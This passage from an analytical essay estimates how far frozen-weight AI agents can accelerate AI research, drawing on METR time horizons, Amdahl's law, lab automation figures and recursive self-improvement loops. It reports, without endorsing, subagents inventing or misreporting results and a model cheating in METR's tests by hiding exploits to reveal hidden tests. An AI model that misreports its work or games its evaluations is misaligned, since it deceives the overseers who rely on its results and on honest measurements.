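This takes little extra work. Even in the last row, the agent makes only about 105 attempts in total, plus the checks. Automatic tests of code can come close to the checks in that row, and having another agent review the work often helps. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result. The main agent had been instructed to double-check, and it caught all five.

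Checks on open-ended work are much worse. The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer that predicts conference decisions about as consistently as a second human committee would. On papers from 2025, it still accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected. This check belongs near the second row of the table, although judging a whole paper is harder than judging a single task.

Now suppose 95 of the 100 tasks are routine, with a check that catches 99% of errors. The other five are decisions, such as whether to drop an approach, and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time. If nothing checks the decisions, the whole project succeeds 16% of the time, and perfect routine work would raise that only to 17%. If a reviewer catches 90% of the bad decisions and the agent properly reconsiders each one it is warned about, the project succeeds 77% of the time. If the agent acts on only one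 warning in three, the success rate is 26%. These numbers are invented, but the last case resembles what happened to the rejected papers, where the reviewers objected and the agents added caveats.

The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. A frozen model given the same context tends to make the same decision again, so a fresh attempt needs a clean context or a different model. The agents in Kirgis's experiment could launch subagents whose context didn't include the failed approaches, but they rarely used them to start over.

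In real projects, unlike in this chain, a team can undo a mistake. If it makes a false assumption in task 10 and notices it in task 60, it loses fifty tasks' work but not the project. Agents should lose less time redoing the work than people would, because METR reports that they are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A laboratory could therefore have its agents restart often, which would reduce its need for good early judgement, but it would still need a way to tell which attempt had gone best.

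### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's results,

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them.

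The horizon has grown quickly. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated o3's horizon at around 110 minutes. According to Favaro and Clark, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used.

One reason is that the suite has few hard tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the version that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. When a model solves most of those, too few failures remain to show where its success rate falls to half. The human completion times are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. When METR (2026) tested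 GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model also cheated by hiding exploits in its submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and the measurement depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

The 50% is also an average over tasks, which can include some that a model always completes and some that it always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not help with the tasks it always fails, and the chance that a project made of ten tasks of this length includes none of them is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%.

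Even so, the rise of the horizon is evidence against the sceptic, because all these models had frozen weights. If a task of several hours required learning on the job, the horizon should have stalled at about that length, but it rose from under two hours to about 12 in roughly a year. METR's original paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, and both are possible within a frozen model's context.

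But 16 hours is two working days, and METR designs its tasks to require no knowledge of a project's history. It compares the models with people who have about five years' experience but know little or nothing about the task beforehand, such as a new hire or a freelancer. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of the work of a professional who knows the project. The test therefore excludes the advantage of knowing the project, which the sceptic thinks matters most, so a rise in the horizon cannot show that this advantage is small. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) also reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

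If the horizon doubled every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, around the end of 2027. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such extrapolations are badly misleading. Citing data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI, he says that between June and October the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the METR trend predicts. A sceptic would expect this gap, because real work in a company includes much of the history and ambiguity that METR leaves out. The gap could narrow as harnesses and notes improve.

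*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new suite that METR released in November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what would count as evidence, and the TabPFN agent made its mistake in that same kind of decision.

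## How much speed-up partial automation gives

AI laboratories currently leave judgement to people because their models' judgement is weak. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Agents write code, monitor training runs and troubleshoot infrastructure. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* compares the agents to a "parallel execution layer" around the researchers.

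A researcher on the filter team who remembers the leaked test questions and the unreliable machines could write a brief each evening. Agents would run the search overnight, and in the morning she would interpret the results and write the next brief. The models' frozen weights would hardly matter, because she would remember the project's history. But the project could advance no faster than she could read, think and write. The sceptic's third premise is that this limit is severe, and that automating the rest of the work speeds up research only a little.

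### The limit from unautomated work

Suppose an improvement to a model takes 100 hours of labour. Agents make 80 of those hours, spent on coding, running and monitoring, go ten times as fast, so that part now takes 8 hours. The other 20 hours, in which people choose the question and interpret the results, still take 20. The improvement now takes 28 hours, and the team is 100/28, or about 3.6, times as fast. If the agents did their part in no time at all, 20 hours would remain, so the team can never be more than 5 times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast,

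speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to point out the limits of computers with many processors.

The figure of 3.6 assumes that people move to the slow part of the work. In a team of ten, eight people might do the routine work and two make the decisions. If everyone keeps the same job, the eight can produce ten times as much code and as many test results, but the two can direct only as much work as before, so the project goes no faster. If five of the eight switch to decisions, seven people make decisions instead of two, and the other three, with their agents, can keep up with them. The project then goes 3.5 times as fast.

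Seven people may not be able to divide the decisions about a single project so easily. They have to keep one another informed, and they can't settle some questions until they have answered others. If doubling the number of people making decisions raises their output by only half, the team does best with eight people on decisions and two on routine work, and the project goes 2.25 times as fast. Nobody knows the right figure for AI research. A laboratory that could split its people among many independent projects would lose less of the speed-up.

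A laboratory might also change its methods to rely more on the work that agents have sped up. For example, if nobody is sure which of five filters is best, agents could test all five instead of a researcher working out which to try. In a standard economic formula that allows automated work to partly replace other work, speeding up 80% of the work tenfold makes the whole 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as fast, and the overall speed-up has no upper limit as the automated work gets faster. But the extra experiments need chips, and a laboratory that is short of them cannot replace much thought with testing. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and that its supply of computing power has also grown significantly since 2025.

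The limit also moves when models take over some of the slow part.

| Share of the work left to people | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest goes 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If people still do 20% of the work, a laboratory gains more from halving that share than from making the agents ten times faster again. A modest improvement in models' judgement could therefore matter more than a large improvement in their coding. Favaro and Clark think the share is already small. They write that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that is direction-setting, and each would steer far more work than before. If people do 5% of the work, the maximum speed-up is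 20-fold. The disagreement with the sceptic is largely about whether setting direction is 5% or 20% of the work, and how much of the rest agents do without help.

Automation can also create work for people. In the example, people might spend the remaining 8 hours of routine work instructing the agents and checking their output. If checking grows with the amount of code, and those 8 hours become 20, the team is only 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic's staff also have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so people have to choose among them. Claude now reviews every proposed code change at the company before it merges. According to Anthropic's own retrospective analysis, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so it can take over only some of the checking.

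### Code share and task share

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. To get this figure, the company counts lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. The remainder includes code that other software generated automatically, so people wrote less than 20%. (Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.)

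The share of code written by agents is a poor measure of the time they save. If engineers keep writing 100 lines a day while agents add 400, the agents' share is 80%, but the engineers have saved no time. Even if agents did replace the engineers' coding, the gain would depend on how much of the job was coding. If coding took 30% of a researcher's time and agents cut that to 3%, she would work about 1.4 times as fast.

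Some of the additional code also does things that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made a class of software errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude, so they did not bring the next model four years closer.

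Anthropic's other measure, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), tracks the share of tasks at different levels of automation. According to Mint, it uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. The share of the work at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

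Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model might give Claude credit for a decision that a person made in an unrecorded conversation. It might also give Claude too little credit if people describe the agents' work as their own.

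If the 26% were a share of the hours the work used to take, and Claude now did those hours' work instantly and without supervision, the company would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If its research has accelerated by more than that, much of the gain must come from work that people still direct closely. The index does show agents quickly taking on more responsibility, with a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolates this trend to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But a task at AL4 still needs a supervisor, and the table above shows how much the speed-up depends on the last few per cent of the work.

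### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

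The 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran, so it would rise if they became slower or repeated their work more often. It does not mean that the research staff has quadrupled.

OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded at real research tasks. A model sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person and judged the outcomes where it could determine them. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic reports a 76% success rate for Claude on its most open-ended tasks in May, but the two figures are not comparable, because Anthropic used a Claude model as the judge and counted a session as a success only if no one had to correct the agent.

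An intervention may take very little time. If a researcher spends 20 minutes writing a brief, 10 minutes correcting the agent and 30 minutes checking the result, a six-hour task takes her one hour. If she first has to work out what the agent did and why it went wrong, the same task may take her three hours, only a twofold speed-up. OpenAI did not publish how long its researchers spent on interventions, which would be a better measure of the research speed-up than the number of interventions.

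It also did not give the reasons researchers stepped in. A researcher might do so because the agent misunderstood the task, or because it did not know about the noisy test or the slow filter. If she had told another agent the same thing a week earlier, she would have lost some time because the weights were fixed. A laboratory could count the repeated corrections in its session logs.

According to OpenAI, agents' success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. Ramez Naam, the critic of extrapolations from METR's time horizon, reads the company's chart as flat. Neither reading measures how much the agents improved, because researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI says its researchers now hand over higher-level and longer tasks more often. Researchers who trust agents more will give them harder problems, so a four-hour task in July may have been harder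 than one in January, and the success rate could have stayed level even though the models improved. Researchers could also have learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the models.

OpenAI classified the tokens its agents produced by type of work, again using a scheme from Epoch AI. Code was the largest category in January. All categories had grown by August, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. This fits the idea that people set the direction. However, token counts are a poor guide to a task's importance, since an agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence but needs thousands of tokens to write a training script.

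### From more code to more releases

Software developers outside the laboratories offer a check on these figures, because the amount of code they write and software they release is public. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

If both figures applied to the same developers, coding would have become 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent. By Amdahl's law, this would mean coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. The estimate is rough because 180% is the top of a range, but about a third is believable, since developers also have to decide what to build, test it, agree on changes and get people to use it.

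The speed-up in AI research may be larger or smaller than this. A laboratory can use a training improvement without waiting for customers to download it, and it can measure many improvements automatically. But a new training method, unlike a new version of an app, has to be tested in experiments on scarce chips.

### Measuring the pace itself

Nobody can directly measure how much AI speeds up a laboratory's research, because there is no identical laboratory without AI to compare it with. The usual substitute is to check whether the laboratory's models are improving faster than they used to.

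In spring 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal. Anthropic also did not claim in its published estimates that the pace had doubled. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successors), Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the September system card for Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

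METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

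METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of it, a number METR considers very uncertain. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The earlier rate already reflects some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so the speed-up compared with having no AI could be larger.

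METR lists other reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Much of the evidence for a change of pace comes from models the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

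Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR and Anthropic researchers are also uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agrees with many of its conclusions and says that AI is speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

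Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains. METR (2026) raised similar objections in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey had too few participants and loosely framed questions.

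METR's own experiment from the spring of 2025 shows how wrong such impressions can be. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 of their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's models are much stronger, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to discount the poll.

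The 12-fold and twofold speed-ups could still both be right. By Amdahl's law, if agents speed up 55% of the work 12-fold and leave the rest unchanged, the whole goes twice as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could then raise the pace to only 2.2 times the original, unless they also took over some of the remaining 45%, so Anthropic would already be close to the limit for its current division of labour. But nobody has measured the 55%, and a smaller gain per person on a larger share of the work would also double the pace. With a fourfold gain, the median in the March poll, agents would have to be speeding up two-thirds of the work to double the pace, and the limit would be 3 times the original.

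METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it is not confident in its conclusion.

A doubling of the pace would also fit Redwood Research's guess that this requires labour to go about five times as fast better than it would fit Anthropic's earlier estimate of about forty times. Staff reported only a twelvefold gain, and probably overestimated it. However, other causes may explain some of the acceleration, and METR thinks they played a large role in late 2025.

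### The part that frozen weights explain

The models behind all these figures are frozen. If METR is right, Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, mostly through AI, without agents that learn on the job. This counts against the sceptic's third premise, unless a doubling counts as "only a little". METR had already criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI substantially accelerates research before fully automating it.

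The figures do not show how much faster research would go if the agents could learn on the job, because people keep some of the work for reasons other than the agents' inability to learn. Agents may lack the judgement for a task even with perfect notes. The laboratory may also want a person to be responsible for some decisions, such as whether to release a model, even if agents could learn on the job.

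In the example with 80% of the work automated, suppose people do some of the remaining 20% only because agents do not remember the project. If agents could learn on the job and do that part ten times as fast, like the rest of their work, the speed-up would rise as follows.

| Share of all work that people keep only because of project memory | Speed-up with frozen models | Speed-up with models that learn | Gain from learning |
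|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 3.6 | None |
| 5% | 3.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 1.5 times |
| 20% | 3.6 | 10 | 2.8 times |

Frozen weights could remove anywhere from none to most of the possible speed-up, depending on how much work people still do because the weights are frozen. OpenAI and Anthropic report how much work agents do, but not why people do the rest. The reasons are also hard to separate in practice. A researcher who notices that a result looks wrong may be using general skill, a memory of last month's failed run, or both.

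OpenAI has some evidence that frozen models can pick up one kind of project knowledge, how to troubleshoot the company's infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions have moved to. Employees say that agents are very good at this troubleshooting. It must draw heavily on knowledge that newcomers once picked up from experienced staff, and frozen models can apparently find enough of that knowledge in code, logs and documents.

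The arrangement also relies on people continuing to learn about their projects, which they used to do by writing the code and running the experiments themselves. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third missed the small favours, such as help with a script, that used to keep colleagues aware of one another's work. The laser builders in Collins's study passed on their know-how through similar contacts. If people learn less about their projects as agents do more of the work, they will take longer to make the decisions left to them, and the 20 hours in the example will grow.

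## Learning from one model generation to the next

A laboratory can learn from experience even if none of its models does. Suppose the filter team's agents run on one frozen model for a year. They find a better filter, write a faster training program and leave thousands of logs. The laboratory then uses the new filter and the faster program to train a new model, with the agents' best sessions as extra training material. The new model is stronger than the old one from the start, and it begins work on its own successor.

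The sceptic's fourth premise is that learning from one model generation to the next cannot make up for what frozen models fail to learn on the job. Whether it can depends on which parts of the old model's work reach the new model and how long the laboratory has to wait for the new model.

### What survives retraining

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so the only things that carry over from the previous generation are the programs, data and notes the laboratory has kept.

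Better algorithms carry over fully to the next generation because they are part of the training program. If the old agents found a better optimiser, every later model benefits from it in every subject. A later model needs to understand the optimiser only if it is trying to improve it further.

Better data carry over to the next model generation almost as well as better algorithms. Filtered text, practice tasks with automatic graders and records of successful sessions are all files that a laboratory can reuse for as many models as it likes. They go out of date faster than good algorithms, though, since a model trained on records of an agent using last year's training program may learn habits that no longer suit this year's.

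Experience from a particular project is the hardest to pass on. The new model can read the old agents' notes, but with the same difficulties the old model had. Getting the knowledge into the new weights is harder. The chat message about the leaked test questions is a few dozen tokens among trillions, and a model that needs many examples to learn something will learn almost nothing from it. The laboratory could write hundreds of practice problems around that one fact, but somebody would first have to decide that it mattered. The knowledge would also be out of date. If training takes two months and a new model arrives every five months, a model's newest records are two months old when it starts work and seven months old when its successor replaces it.

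Some know-how can pass from one model to the next through the harness instead. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that even powerful agents struggled to manage the training of other models, but did well on PostTrainBench with a harness that packaged people's best practices. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), agents write part of that know-how themselves. As they train successive versions of a model, they revise their diagnostic tools, memory and reusable skills, and carry these over to the next version. The resulting models matched or beat ones that people had trained for mathematics and coding.

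A frozen model's project experience is all in files, so a laboratory loses none of it when it switches to a stronger model. A model that stored experience in its weights would be harder to replace, because its successor could not simply copy those weights, especially if the architectures differed. The laboratory would have to reproduce months of learning from whatever records it had kept, or stay with the weaker model for its project experience.

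### How short the intervals can get

Suppose a new model takes 12 months of research at the original speed and then 2 months of training, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. The interval before the *n*th new model is

12 / 1.5ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 months,

which gives 14 months, then 10, 7.3 and 5.6. The research shrinks towards nothing, but the training doesn't, so the intervals approach 2 months. However good the models become, they can arrive at most seven times as often as at the start. This is Amdahl's law again, with the training run in place of the decisions that people keep.

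If training took no time, the research for every future generation would fit into 36 months, because 12 + 8 + 5.3 + … adds up to 36. A simple model can therefore predict infinitely many generations by a fixed date. With two months of training each time, ten generations take about 55 months and the next ten take at least another 20 months.

A laboratory can lower this floor by making each training run shorter than the last, or by fine-tuning the existing model instead of training a new one. The table compares the original example with a case where each run is 20% shorter than the one before, and a case where each generation comes from a half-month fine-tuning run.

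| Generation | Research | Interval with 2-month runs | Interval with ever shorter runs | Interval with fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 14 | 14 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The last two columns are too optimistic because they are calculated with the same 1.5-fold gain per generation. A shorter training run on the same chips uses less computing power, so part of each efficiency improvement saves time instead of improving the model. Fine-tuning keeps the old architecture, including its weaknesses. The differences are also small in the early generations, when training is only a seventh of the cycle and faster research matters much more.

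Real laboratories start research on the next model before the current one is finished, so their intervals can be shorter than in the example. But an idea that comes a day too late for one training run can only be used in the next, and the agents cannot benefit from it until that run has finished.

The example also assumes that every generation needs the same amount of research. If each needed 1.25 times as much as the last, because the easy improvements had already been made, the intervals would be 14, 12, 10.3 and 8.9 months. If each needed 1.5 times as much, every interval would be 14 months. Which assumption is closest to the truth depends on the returns to research, meaning how much software improves with each doubling of total research effort.

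### Training time as an obstacle

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI could do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. They treat training time as one of two major obstacles to runaway progress, along with the shortage of chips for experiments. Training the most powerful models occupies large data centres for months, which would slow progress if each generation could produce only a slightly better one.

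They suggest several ways around the delay caused by long training runs. Better harnesses, better prompts and short fine-tuning runs can all improve an AI system without a long training run. Researchers might also find ways to modify parts of an existing model, or switch to a kind of AI that needs much less training. Or they could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still train the model with ten times as much effective computing power.

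Eth and Davidson also point out that companies choose how long to train a model. They accept long runs today partly because the finished model will stay useful for a while. If models went out of date within weeks, companies would have reason to finish sooner. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though they accept that every workaround for long training runs might fail or fall short.

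Davidson tried to estimate the delay from retraining in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His median guess is that, once AI does all the research, software has to become twice as good about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, the laboratory also has to halve the length of its training run for the whole cycle to go twice as fast. This requires a sixth doubling of software, so each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer to reach. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after one doubling of software, retraining makes that two, and the acceleration takes twice as long.

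His spreadsheet gives a larger delay. In one version, software improves to infinity, which stands in for the real limit, after 5 months without retraining. With retraining, this takes 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days and 10 months if it lasts 30. The spreadsheet starts with a full-length run when software is already improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025, while the 20% estimate assumes that laboratories have been shortening their runs all along. So training time matters most if automation arrives suddenly, and a laboratory that expects it can prepare by shortening its runs.

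Both estimates depend on a laboratory being able to spread a training run over enough chips to finish it early. Davidson says retraining could slow progress much more if this is impossible. His calculations also begin when AI has taken over all the research. Until then, the work people still do will probably take up more of the cycle than training does.

### Several rounds in practice

Researchers have begun to run such loops on a small scale. In *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), agents post-trained an Nvidia model with 30 billion weights for a public Nvidia contest of reasoning puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule. The work took four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight agents started from the same base model and the same working code. One reran the baseline to measure the noise, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change.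 Once the code was set up, the agents edited the data and the training program, launched the runs, fixed what broke and wrote up the results without human intervention.

| Round | Score on the agents' own test | Score on the contest leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the agents' model ranked eighth of about 4,000.

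By the third round, the agents had raised their internal test score to a record, mostly by training harder on equation puzzles, the model's weakest area. The leaderboard score hardly moved. When an agent cut back the equation training, its internal score on equations fell but the leaderboard score held up. The agent that planned the rounds then told the others to look for changes that might raise the leaderboard score while lowering the internal one. Shi and colleagues call this a discovery about which evidence to trust. The TabPFN agent got this kind of decision wrong. The agents here, though, could detect the problem because they had a leaderboard, which an open research question lacks.

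The agents kept no memory between rounds, and winning changes never went into the shared starting code. Only a log of findings and the search policy carried over, including a growing list under the heading "Don't waste budget on". An earlier version failed, in which specialised agents passed unfinished work to one another as a human team would. Shi and colleagues think that unnoticed differences piled up along with the intended changes and made the results impossible to compare. For this kind of problem, starting afresh with a short written record worked better than building on earlier work.

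The campaign ran only once, and a repeat might have ended a point higher or lower. The planning agent also consulted the leaderboard after every round, so the final score comes from a test that had already guided the search. Shi and colleagues describe no step in which the trained model was used to do the research, so the repeated improvements to it didn't make the next round of research any faster.

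They have also applied the system to models with 120 and 550 billion weights, where no human result exists for comparison. Each trial at that size takes a lot of compute. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce this by training a model to propose improvements and rewarding it mostly for predicted gains, with a few real training runs to keep the predictions accurate. Its success would depend on how good the predictions are, and in TasteVal the models' ability to predict results was improving slowly.

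Gains can also shrink from one round to the next. In *Recursively Self-Improving Electromagnetic Spectrum Agents* (2026), a system with a 32-billion-weight model raised its score from 64.8% to 68.5% in one round and to 70.3% by the third, but only to 70.4% by the fifth. In a test of whether earlier experience helped with later improvements, the system started from the same version each time and did 2.2 points better when it inherited its history and some diagnostic rules than when it inherited nothing. The raw history alone gave nearly all of that gain. A system with an 8-billion-weight model got no benefit from inheriting anything. Experience can help the next round, but perhaps only if the model is good enough to use it.

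#### Does the improver itself improve?

Many loops can produce a better system, but progress becomes self-reinforcing only if the system also gets better at making improvements. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) checked how often researchers test this in 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 60% of the studies, researchers tested the result on tasks that had not been used to choose the changes. In only 22% did they run the whole loop at least twice and check the results independently. These figures are probably too high, because an AI assistant did much of the classification, and the shares were 45% and 14% in the random sample that people checked.

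Repetition matters because a loop can appear to improve by luck. Chen and colleagues consider a system that tests 99 changes, none of which helps, and accepts any that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, the system will accept about four changes on average and report a steady rise.

Even a real rise doesn't show that the improver is getting better, because the system changes at the same time. Gains may grow with the same improver if the system reaches a state that is easier to improve, and they may shrink with a better improver if the system is nearing its ceiling. A swap test controls for this by giving the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing the results. Only four of the 26 studies that claim a better improver ran this test. In one, which tested a system named MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2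 points and the original added 4.9. The later improver also did better in two others, and the fourth had mixed results.

TasteVal is much like a swap test for commercial models. It gave all 20 models the same problems and chip time, and the later ones did far better. But people directed most of the research behind those models, so the result cannot show how much each generation contributed to the next.

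Developers must also choose which versions to keep. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the best current agent may not produce the strongest descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, therefore keeps an archive of many versions and develops several lines from it. A company that trains one enormous model at a time cannot afford many such lines. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It finds no proof that such systems can reliably accelerate.

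### Updating the weights after release

A lab could shorten the cycle much further by continuing to train a model while it is in use, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of weekly and then daily retraining. It would then be hard to say whether the lab had a series of frozen models or one model that kept learning.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A weight that training adjusts to fit new examples may also support an unrelated skill, such as French grammar or an older programming language. If the new examples don't use that skill, its decline doesn't increase the training error, so training doesn't correct it. A model trained for a week only on the filter team's logs might know the project better but write worse code.

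The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. A laboratory already has its old data, so replay mostly takes extra computing power. Training on ten million tokens of logs and ninety million tokens of older text takes ten times as much computing power as training on the logs alone, but still a tiny fraction of what the original training run took. Another remedy is to leave the main weights unchanged and train a small extra set, which the laboratory can remove if it does harm. This protects the old skills but limits how much the model can change.

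Google researchers have tried building the solution into the network. Their Titans design, from the end of 2024, has a memory module that changes its own weights while the model is reading, and changes them more when the text is surprising. The largest version they tested had only 760 million weights. In later work on Nested Learning, they took an existing Llama model, replaced some of its fixed layers with layers that update at different speeds, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. They then gave it two rare languages to learn, one after the other. An ordinary model, which could keep the languages only in its context, lost much of the first when it was given the second. The modified model, with three speeds of updating, did nearly as well as if it had been given only one language.

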